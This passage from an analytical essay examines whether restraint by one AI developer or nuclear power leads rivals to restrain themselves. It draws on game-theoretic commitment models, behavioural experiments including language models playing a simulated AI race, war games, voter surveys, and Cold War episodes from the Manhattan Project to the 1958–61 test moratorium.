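Roussel and colleagues' model of superintelligence has a similar case. If the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2 and C, the loss from a catastrophe, is 3, the frontrunner does best to pause even though the laggard races. If the frontrunner could commit to racing unless the laggard paused, the laggard would pause, because by the model's formulas its payoff is 0.12 if both pause and −0.35 if both race. But carrying out the threat would lower the frontrunner's payoff from 0.45 to 0.30 and raise the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 15%, so the laggard might reasonably doubt the threat and keep racing.

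Schelling recommends writing a threat's terms so that they leave as little room for judgment as possible. Once a threat has failed, neither side wants it carried out, so the rival will expect the threatener to use any loophole. The terms should refer to acts that everyone can see, even if those acts don't matter in themselves. A government worried about a secret training project might threaten to penalize any undeclared data center, which is easier to detect than the training.

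Rivals must also be able to see whether a promised response has been carried out. In 1950, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. Schelling judged this scheme implausible because the agency had not fixed the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything. A lab has the same problem if it promises to go slower than it otherwise would have but doesn't publish its original schedule.

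### Promises that lapse

A promise that ends when a rival defects can be more reassuring than an unconditional one. The condition limits how much the maker can lose by keeping the promise, so the rival has less reason to suspect that the maker will abandon it under pressure, as Anthropic abandoned its promise to limit risk regardless of what its competitors did. The condition also gives the rival a reason not to defect, because it would lose the benefits of the promise.

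Making a promise conditional on a rival's restraint can also cause it to fail. Suppose two labs each promise to hold back as long as the other does, and each has a 3% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. The arrangement then has less than an even chance of lasting a year, even if both labs are honest. Adding parties makes it more fragile. If a promise depends on five rivals and each has an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is 59%.

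A condition can also make a promise worthless as a signal. A lab that is sure some competitor will always refuse to pause gives up nothing by promising to pause if everyone else does. Trustworthy and untrustworthy labs would both make that promise, as with the free statement in the earlier example. The promise is informative only if rivals might meet its condition.

Schelling's work suggests a way to make such promises less brittle. He proposed that a donor cut foreign aid slightly after each small misuse, because ending all aid would hurt both sides too much for the threat to be believable. A lab could similarly respond to a small breach by shortening its own delay by a few weeks. A false alarm would do limited damage, and the rival could learn from a mild penalty that the lab meant what it said. This wouldn't work against a rival that could win the race with a single large breach.

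### Choosing alike without a signal

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* that rational players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without any signal or commitment, an idea he called superrationality. If two players reason in exactly the same way, they will reach the same answer. Each should therefore compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperate because mutual cooperation is better.

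The argument doesn't require exact copies. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, let p be the chance that the rival holds back if a country holds back, and r the chance that the rival holds back if the country accelerates. The country's expected payoff is 3 + 3p if it holds back and 5 + 2r if it accelerates. If the rival is equally likely to match either choice, holding back is better when that likelihood is above 80%. In the assurance game, the likelihood only needs to be above 50%.

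Philosophers disagree about whether these are the right probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter. One country's private decision doesn't cause the other's, so the country should accelerate, which is better whatever its rival has chosen. Evidential decision theory treats the country's choice as evidence about its rival's, so it can recommend holding back. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, also recommends holding back when the rivals are exact copies, because an agent should choose as if it were setting the result of its reasoning everywhere the same reasoning takes place. On that view, a rival's behavior can depend on the agent's choice even if no signal can reach the rival.

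A record of similar behavior isn't enough to support this argument. If a rival holds back 10% of the time when a country holds back and 5% of the time when the country races, their choices will usually match because both usually race. Holding back would still be a mistake, because its expected payoff is 3.3, compared with 5.1 for racing.

AI developers are also much less alike than Hofstadter's ideal players. They disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be and how good it would be to win. Each sees test results that the others don't. A leader deciding whether to give up its lead faces a different problem from a follower deciding whether to stop catching up, so even identical reasoning could lead them to different choices. And if a developer holds back on superrational grounds, its choice is evidence only about rivals that accept the same argument. When Hofstadter put a prisoner's dilemma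 to 20 of his friends, 14 defected.

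## Experiments, war games and surveys

Hofstadter's friends each chose once and never saw what the others had done. An AI developer can watch its rivals and change course, so experiments with repeated choices match its situation more closely. In an experiment, researchers can also vary one side's restraint, which nobody can do with real AI companies.

### Testing Osgood's plan

Psychologists tested GRIT, Osgood's plan for small unilateral concessions, by having people play a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that followed a script. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tried four scripts on 32 individuals and 32 groups over 30 rounds. In the GRIT script, the opponent stated a general intention, announced each choice in advance, and retaliated to some extent when exploited. In a competitive script, the opponent used its announcements to deceive,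 and in another it played tit-for-tat, copying the other side's last move.

In another experiment, 96 people each played with a simulated player that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. In the middle ten, it either kept cooperating half the time or announced and carried out GRIT, a conciliatory strategy with some retaliation. People cooperated more when it used GRIT, even if they chose second in each round and so could have exploited it most easily.

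This is evidence that restraint can influence a rival, but the two versions differed in several ways. The GRIT player explained itself, made concessions and punished exploitation, so the comparison can't show which behavior people responded to.

Another experiment suggests that punishment affects cooperation. When the player penalized the simulated opponent, it retaliated, then made a series of honest promises to cooperate. Players cooperated more at first if the retaliation had matched their own penalty. The difference soon faded, probably because the opponent kept its promises even when players took advantage of them. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, rivals also exploit unconditional restraint.

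Talk seems to achieve much less than a record of good conduct. Feltovich tested both in a trust game, where an investor decides whether to give money to an allocator, who then decides how much to return. Letting investors see the allocator's previous decision raised cooperation substantially, while letting the allocator send a message had little effect. Standard theory predicts that neither will help, because a selfish allocator keeps everything either way. Under signaling models, the players were right to ignore messages that any allocator could send, but they trusted past behavior more than standard theory justifies.

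### How long the game lasts

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found more cooperation than others had and attributed the conflicting results to differences in technique.

Later results are more consistent. In a 2018 review, the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found that people cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue after each round. Many appear to use strategies like tit-for-tat. But cooperation can be rare even when it is an equilibrium. It becomes common when cooperating is a good bet for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

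This is a much stricter condition, as the RAND prisoner's dilemma shows. Two countries can sustain restraint with a grim trigger if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below one half. But if a country isn't sure whether its rival is following a grim trigger or will race from the start, the RAND payoffs make following one better than racing only if the chance that the rival is doing so is more than twice the chance of AGI arriving in that round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, the country needs to be more than 20% confident in its rival. If AGI has a 40% chance, it needs to be more than 80% confident. Restraint could therefore collapse when the chance of AGI is well below one half, even though restraint is still an equilibrium there.

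People in these experiments often play the same game many times with new partners, so they can learn from arrangements that fail, whereas AI developers may not be able to try again after a failure.

### A race for two pounds

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired about 340 people online, each playing a technology company. Each pair competed for a prize of 100 points, worth £2, in the race described earlier, where unsafe moves are faster. Unsafe moves also paid more in each round, but the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

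The table gives each player's expected points if both play the same way throughout. It also shows the share of unsafe moves that the researchers' evolutionary model predicted and the share that participants made from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Points if both are always safe | Points if both are always unsafe | Unsafe moves, predicted | Unsafe moves, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
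| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

If players had to stick to one kind of move, this would be an assurance game at the two higher risks. At 90% risk, a pair that always played safe could expect more than eight times as many points as a pair that always played unsafe. Yet participants played unsafe just as often as at 60%, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. Their model came close to the observed behavior only when they assumed that payoffs very weakly influenced which strategies people copied.

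The opponent's last move better predicted what participants would do. If a participant had just been safe, their odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had been unsafe. This fits the models in which safety choices are complements, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the researchers looked for the pattern only after finding nothing in their planned comparisons. The pattern may also have arisen because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In a regression that allowed for this, the odds ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

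The effect in the paper's title is also limited, because players who were behind were more likely to be unsafe mainly when both players had been safe in the previous round. Among players who had just been unsafe, those who were ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

The experiment also leaves out shared danger. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so a reckless opponent could beat a careful player but couldn't bring disaster on both. It can't test the claim in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms will slow down to avoid a disaster that would hurt them all. Participants also stood to lose only a few pounds, and they didn't have to answer to shareholders or generals.

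### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* put seven language models through the same race. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time. The figure was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

The averages don't show how differently the players behaved. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so at those two levels it followed the evolutionary model much more closely than people did. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what Claude Sonnet 5 would do, as it was for people, but it barely helped predict what GPT-5-nano would do.

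A short change to the prompt could outweigh these differences. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very averse to them, raised unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, was almost unrelated to unsafe play. Someone who uses language models to simulate rival labs may therefore get results that mostly reflect the temperament they wrote into the prompt.

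A model can also make plausible moves without understanding the game. The researchers tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules of the race correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. This model was not one of the seven, and larger models may do better. Still, a simulation provides little evidence about strategy unless somebody has checked that the players can track the state of the race.

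### Role-playing the race

In the war game Intelligence Rising, teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

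In the games, technology companies almost always raced when all research was public. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build advanced AI jointly, and usually at least one party secretly broke it. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced kind of AI whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Ignorance about AI doesn't explain this, since at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

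In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. In the formal models, a laggard chooses how fast and how carefully to go, but cannot launch a cyberattack or a war. The risk of attack gives a leader another reason to care how its rival reacts. The facilitators came to think that each side needs a guarantee that it will keep its autonomy if the other wins. In the models' terms, such a guarantee would lower enmity, which is how bad it is to lose to a rival.

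Games tended to go better when governments coordinated or when teams paused before reaching AGI. The best chances came from recognizing the problem early, building trust over years, and eventually signing treaties with strict verification. Teams that negotiated at the last minute usually failed to find terms that suited both governments, and one side often broke the agreements they did sign. This is consistent with Gan's finding that an agreement becomes harder to police as the time needed to catch up shrinks.

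The lessons, though, are the impressions of three people who also designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper. Facilitators filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. The designers set up the game to make companies race ahead unless governments acted, so the races partly reflect the rules. Many players also knew why the organizers worried about AI races and may have acted out the story they expected.

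The games show that people who know the dangers will race when they are given victory conditions and only an imaginary world is at risk. No one replayed a game changing only one team's restraint, so the games can't show how often a rival would have slowed down if another team had done so first.

### What voters say about restraint

Governments are more likely to reciprocate a rival's restraint if they don't expect a backlash at home. In a survey of 2,702 registered American voters by the polling firm Change Research, reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026), a majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even when told that the United States might lose its lead to China. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on 1,007 likely voters, found that most preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules.

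*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) described a similar result from March, although the poll's sponsor was a coalition of creative organizations that campaigns for responsible AI use.

Americans also want the United States to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* is based on a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people. In another survey, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important but preferred to have multinational or public-private partnerships manage advanced systems. A voter can consistently want the United States to stay ahead and prefer rules that bind everyone.

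The way a survey question mentions a rival can change people's answers. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, the share of people who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after they considered the threat of China taking the lead. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* found that most messages about the dangers of an arms race had little effect, but one reduced support for investing in military AI by 27%.

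People can support joint restraint even after being reminded that rivals may not cooperate. CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, presented people with arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including the argument that abstaining could give enemies an advantage. Afterwards, 74% favored the treaty, down from 81% in 2024. Voters may still doubt that such a treaty would hold. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI.

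These questions are mostly about whether people would accept a loss if China raced ahead, or whether they would like an agreement that bound both countries. Researchers could tell some respondents, chosen at random, that China had matched an American slowdown and tell the rest that it had not. The difference between the groups' answers would show whether Chinese restraint made American restraint more popular. But voters would risk nothing by answering, and officials who agreed with them might still decide that slowing down was too dangerous.

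## Did nuclear rivals react to each other's weapons?

Officials in Washington and Moscow faced similar decisions during the Cold War. Each time a new weapon became possible, they had to guess whether the other side would build it even if their own side didn't. Historians can now check some of those guesses against what the rival was doing.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the best known of them, which describe how the arms of two countries, x and y, change over time:

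dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is how fast the first country's arms are growing. The term ky is its reaction to its rival's arms, and k measures how strong that reaction is. The term −ax, which Richardson called fatigue, is the drag from the cost of the arms the country already has. The constant g is grievance, a push toward arming that doesn't depend on either side's arsenal. The second equation has the same three terms for the rival, with l measuring how strongly it reacts to the first country's arms. A fixed rival is one for which l is zero.

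Arms stop changing when both speeds are zero. The first country's arms are then x = (k/a)y + g/a, a straight-line reaction function. If x = 0.5y + 10 and y = 0.5x + 10, both countries settle at 20. The table shows what happens if the first country's constant then falls from 10 to 4, perhaps because a new government has fewer grievances.

| | First country | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 | 20 |
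| After it, if the rival reacts | 12 | 16 |
| After it, if the rival stays at 20 | 14 | 20 |

If the rival reacts, it disarms by 4, which lets the first country cut 2 more than it otherwise would. If neither country reacted to the other, each would start at 10, and the first could drop to 4 while its rival stayed at 10.

The countries' arms levels settle only if ab is greater than kl, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction. Suppose instead that x = 1.2y − 4 and y = 1.2x − 4, with a and b both equal to 1. The countries could stay at 20 each, but both would eventually arm without limit if their combined total rose above 40, and both would eventually disarm if it fell below 40. Two countries with 21 each would race, but if one cut its arms to 18, the total would be 39 and both would eventually disarm. Strong reactions therefore make a race escalate faster, but they also make one country's restraint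 have more effect on the other.

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Unlike players in game theory, the countries in his model don't work out a best reply to their rivals. But governments do sometimes adopt a fixed rule for responding to rivals' arms. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

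### McNamara and Wohlstetter

In his September 1967 speech "Mutual Deterrence", US defense secretary Robert McNamara made action and reaction the standard account of the nuclear arms race. He said that whatever either side intended, its build-up would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction*, 2014). He also explained that these reactions might be too large because American planners had to assume "a worst plausible case". If both sides plan this way, each arms against a bigger threat than it faces.

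At a summit lunch that June, McNamara had explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defenses were destabilizing. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked McNamara's account in two 1974 *Foreign Policy* articles. He developed his case in a 1976 essay, which Zarate and Sokolski (2009) reprint in *Nuclear Heuristics*. In 1976 dollars, American spending on strategic nuclear forces fell from $32.6 billion in fiscal year 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976. The strategic arsenal's total explosive power had peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level.

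Wohlstetter also checked 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defense secretaries gave Congress between 1962 and 1972. The middle of the forecast range exceeded the true figure only twice, and the top of the range reached it only nine times. He thought the way officials presented the forecasts had hidden how bad they were. For example, a forecaster might predict every year that an adversary will add 10 missiles, while the adversary adds 100. After nine years the adversary has 900 missiles, so the forecaster predicts a total of 910 for the tenth year, when the true total is 1,000. The predicted total is 91% of the true one, although the forecaster missed nine-tenths of that year's new missiles. When Wohlstetter excluded the silos that American intelligence already knew about, the forecasts of new Soviet silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) averaged about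 a third of the true number.

In the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Paul S. Warnke accused Wohlstetter of choosing his measures selectively. Warnke's grandfather, an arms control negotiator, had been Wohlstetter's main opponent in the original debate. American officials had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the Soviet Union's progress with multiple warheads, and the United States was far ahead in missile warheads. Wohlstetter's own figures show that the number of American offensive warheads rose by about half between the late 1950s and 1972, although their average power fell by more than three-quarters. Spending fell partly because the United States retired some very expensive forces, including nearly 1,500 medium bombers, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that it was competing less hard.

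Wohlstetter did show that American strategic spending was not spiraling upward, and that officials in the 1960s did not routinely exaggerate how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. But whether the United States was reacting to the Soviet Union depends on what it would have spent if the Soviets had built less. In Richardson's terms, a country's arms can fall because fatigue has grown or grievance has eased, even while it still reacts to its rival.

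### Did the Soviets respond to American restraint?

Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, cite him in arguing that American restraint has almost never led others to restrain themselves. They wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy to rebut critics of American nuclear modernization. They also say that American inaction sometimes prompted the Soviets to build. If so, Soviet behavior wasn't fixed, and the two sides' choices were at least sometimes strategic substitutes.

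*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) includes interviews from a 1995 Pentagon-funded study in which former Soviet officials gave a different explanation. They said the Soviets wanted more ICBMs because they believed the United States was trying to stay ahead. Almost all said they had thought the United States was preparing for a first strike. But they also described a defense industry so powerful that it delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for. When some officials proposed cutting the number of missiles, industry leaders objected that this would cause unemployment.

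These are memories from years after the events, and military men had reasons to blame the industrialists. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded by what they said about industry's influence. But if the officials were right about Soviet fears, those fears could also explain Brown's observation. In 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers on land and 656 launchers on submarines. A Soviet government determined to overcome that lead, and convinced that the United States meant to keep it, would have kept building through several years of American budget cuts. Brown's pattern therefore fits both a rival whose behavior was fixed and one that was reacting slowly to earlier American weapons.

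### Looking for reactions in the numbers

Researchers often use a statistical test to check whether a rival's past military spending helps predict a country's current spending, after accounting for the country's own past spending. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, applied a test of this kind to twelve pairs of countries that people often describe as being in arms races. In most pairs, each country's spending was independent of the other's.

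Later studies have found only slightly more support for Richardson's model. In *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005) found some sign of a long-run relationship between Greek and Turkish military spending, but not the one the model predicts. According to Smith, India and Pakistan fitted the model better from 1962 to 1997. The pattern then seemed to break down at about the time both became openly nuclear powers.

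Researchers have found more reciprocity in states' general behavior toward each other. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, studied all three powers because earlier work had mostly left China out. They found a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine, in which a government mostly carries on as before, and complex, asymmetrical connections among the three relationships. In their book *Three-Way Street*, they note that game theorists, psychologists and quantitative researchers had all recommended making cooperative gestures and reciprocating the other side's. Their results give this advice some support, but routine could easily outweigh the response to a single gesture. A government that reciprocates diplomatic gestures also may not cut its weapons programs in response to them.

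Reactions between rivals are hard to identify, so the weak results for military spending don't prove that rivals ignore each other. If generals and contractors in each of two countries push its spending up by 5% a year, the two countries' spending will rise together without either reacting to the other. Richardson pointed to the exponential growth of military spending by Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914 as evidence of reactions, but domestic pressures in each country could have produced the same curve.

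A country that relies on forecasts can react to a rival's weapons before the rival builds them. McNamara told Congress that because weapons took so long to build, he had to plan against Soviet forces at least five years ahead. If the United States builds missiles in 1962 to match Soviet missiles expected in 1967, a statistical test could wrongly suggest that the Soviets were reacting to the Americans. If the Soviets never build those missiles, the data will show the American buildup but not the forecast that prompted it.

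A third country can also hide a real reaction between two rivals, or make it look as if there is one when there isn't. In his speech on action and reaction, McNamara endorsed a limited missile defense, ostensibly against China. If the Soviets responded to it, they were responding to an American decision that was officially about China. Two countries that arm against the same enemy may also seem to be racing each other.

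Even strong reactions can be missing from the data. In the first Richardson example, each country cuts its arms by half a unit for every unit its rival gives up. But if both stay at 20 for thirty years, a statistician can't measure this reaction because neither country's arms change. The best evidence would come from a change in one country's arms that was unrelated to its rival, such as cuts forced by a budget crisis.

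Researchers also have to choose which weapons or budgets to count, how to convert currencies and how much time to allow for a reaction. Smith warns that these choices let them keep searching until they find a result that confirms what they already believed. Records of particular decisions can help where the statistics can't, because they show what officials believed about a rival at the time.

### The German bomb

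The United States began its atomic bomb program largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter written mainly by Leo Szilard, that fission could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists who later joined the American program, the Manhattan Project, believed that Germany had a head start.

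Germany started a uranium project in 1939. But by early 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of most of the research. The physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues continued with modest funding, mainly trying to build a reactor, but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around then because his reason for joining, the threat of a German bomb, was gone. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered.

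The Americans had misread Germany's progress. Germany's behavior was also effectively fixed, because its leaders didn't know about the secret Manhattan Project and so couldn't respond to it. British intelligence secretly recorded Heisenberg and other captured scientists in August 1945, and several at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. Historians are nearly certain that Germany was years away from a bomb but less sure why. Most point to a shortage of resources, the army's judgment about timing and scientific mistakes, while the journalist Thomas Powers has argued that Heisenberg deliberately held the project back.

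The original decision was still reasonable, because in 1941 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and losing that race would have been catastrophic. The case for racing was much weaker once the Alsos papers arrived, but by then the project no longer depended on fear of a German bomb.

The American program did influence the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. Soviet spies were already reporting on the Western projects, and after Hiroshima Stalin ordered a crash program. By racing against Germany, which was barely trying to build a bomb, the United States sped up the program of the Soviet Union, which became its main rival for the next forty years.

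### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission then reviewed its whole program, and a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* addressed whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. One such bomb could destroy 100 square miles or more.

The commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), unanimously opposed a crash program, with one member absent, but they disagreed about what to promise. Six of them, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally never to build the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi favored something closer to a conditional commitment, in which the United States would invite other countries to join a pledge and make its own decision depend on the Soviet reply.

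Neither group relied on Soviet goodwill. The six argued that building the Super would not stop the Soviets from building one, and that the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs if they used one. The committee also thought the country might need to produce more material for ordinary atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test. If so, the United States could have kept a pledge for years and still found out in time if the Soviets broke it.

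President Truman decided against them on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. By one participant's account, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. He doesn't seem to have asked whether they would build it if the United States did not. Oppenheimer dropped his opposition after a breakthrough in 1951 showed that the bomb would work. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes this largely to his belief that the Soviets would inevitably build one, although he later testified that the new design was also "technically sweet".

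Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought that American restraint would have achieved nothing. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and his circle already understood what the weapon could do and would have gone ahead regardless, seeing an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness. The dates support him, since Soviet physicists were working on hydrogen bomb designs by 1948, before Truman had made any decision about the weapon. Sakharov was a young physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, but the historian David Holloway, who studied the Soviet program in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), also thought it very unlikely that Stalin would have reciprocated.

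McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in the 1980s that the United States had missed a chance because Truman's government never seriously explored a mutual agreement not to test hydrogen bombs, which each side could have checked from a distance. In 1952 Bundy was secretary to a government panel that suggested postponing the first American test and seeking such an agreement. The United States tested its bomb anyway that November, and Stalin died four months later. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

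Sakharov and Bundy were mostly answering different questions. Sakharov judged what Stalin would have done if the United States had simply stopped, while Bundy considered an offer that nobody made and that Stalin's successors might have answered. The Soviet decision to begin work on the weapon was probably fixed, and historians are fairly confident of this because the work had already started. Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a test ban before it had a finished design.

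Bundy's case doesn't require good odds of success, because the United States would have lost little by trying. The physicist Herbert York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee had been basically right, because the United States had enough atomic bombs to deter an attack even if the Soviets had tested a hydrogen bomb first. York had hindsight, though. In January 1950 Truman didn't know how long either country would need to build one, and that same week the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to having passed American atomic secrets to the Soviets.

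### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence analysts soon estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

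The missile gap was in America's favor. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped intelligence analysts cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably even lower. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* credits increased American production with reversing the gap by 1962, but there had been no Soviet lead in ICBMs to reverse. Historians are very sure of this because later Soviet evidence agrees with the photographs.

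Wohlstetter noted that the Americans had overestimated Soviet ICBMs but underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, and that by 1963 the two errors roughly canceled out. The Soviets were building many missiles, but American analysts had wrongly assumed that the United States would be the first target. The analysts had also believed Khrushchev when he exaggerated Soviet strength, and his bluff encouraged the United States to build more.

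It is harder to say how much of the American build-up came from the false alarm. Plans for the Minuteman and Polaris missiles were under way before Kennedy took office, and he expanded and sped up both programs in early 1961, before the new estimate. But correcting the estimate didn't end the build-up. In December 1962, more than a year after the gap had disappeared, McNamara privately advised Kennedy to take the number of weapons that any reasonable person would say the country needed, "double it and buy it". By then he was insuring against uncertainty, and a better count of existing Soviet missiles could remove only part of that uncertainty.

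The Soviets then built hundreds of ICBMs, and by 1971 they had more missiles than the United States. McNamara came to think this was partly a reaction to the American build-up. In the interviews, Soviet officials described a leadership afraid of falling permanently behind, which supports his view. Historians also point to the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and the influence of the defense industry. They can't say with confidence how much smaller the Soviet force would have been if the United States had stopped earlier. The United States misread the Soviet Union in 1960, and the Soviets probably became more responsive afterwards.

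Embarrassment over the missile gap may have contributed to later underestimates of Soviet forces. In 1964 McNamara warned Congress that the United States had consistently overestimated Soviet ICBM strength, citing three forecasts from 1959 to 1961. The new forecast he presented for 1967 turned out to be about 120 silos too low, and the next year's forecast for 1967 was even lower.

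## What followed when one side disarmed or paused first

The missile build-ups show how a rival responds to more weapons. The best evidence of how it responds to restraint comes from occasions when the United States or the Soviet Union disarmed or paused before the other had agreed to do the same. Historians know five such cases well, and the responses ranged from matching cuts within eight days to a secret build-up.

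### The test moratorium of 1958–61

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing, having just finished a series of tests. It called on the United States and Britain to stop too, and kept the right to resume if they didn't. The Soviet Union gave up little by stopping then, because its scientists had results to analyze and the Americans were about to start a large series in the Pacific.

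The Americans went ahead with their series. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from October 31, when treaty talks would begin, if the Soviets also held off. Both sides then hurried to test before a pause took effect. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, up from 32 the year before. The Soviet Union resumed in September and carried out 34 over the year, the last on November 3.

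Each side could detect the other's explosions in the atmosphere, but small underground ones were hard to tell from earthquakes. Experts from both sides had proposed a worldwide network of about 180 monitoring posts, but nobody built it. The moratorium's terms were also loose. Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France had never joined, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960.

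Neither superpower carried out a full nuclear test for almost 34 months. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on September 1. It carried out 59 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviets had been getting ready while they were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later but wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

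Khrushchev blamed the French tests, but he had stronger reasons. He was confronting the West over Berlin, and his weapons designers had new warheads to test. When Andrei Sakharov objected in July 1961 that new tests would mainly help the Americans, Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues.

The United States lost several months in atmospheric testing and then caught up, conducting 96 tests in 1962 to the Soviets' 79. President Kennedy said the experience had taught Americans "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

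### Kennedy's speech and the Limited Test Ban Treaty

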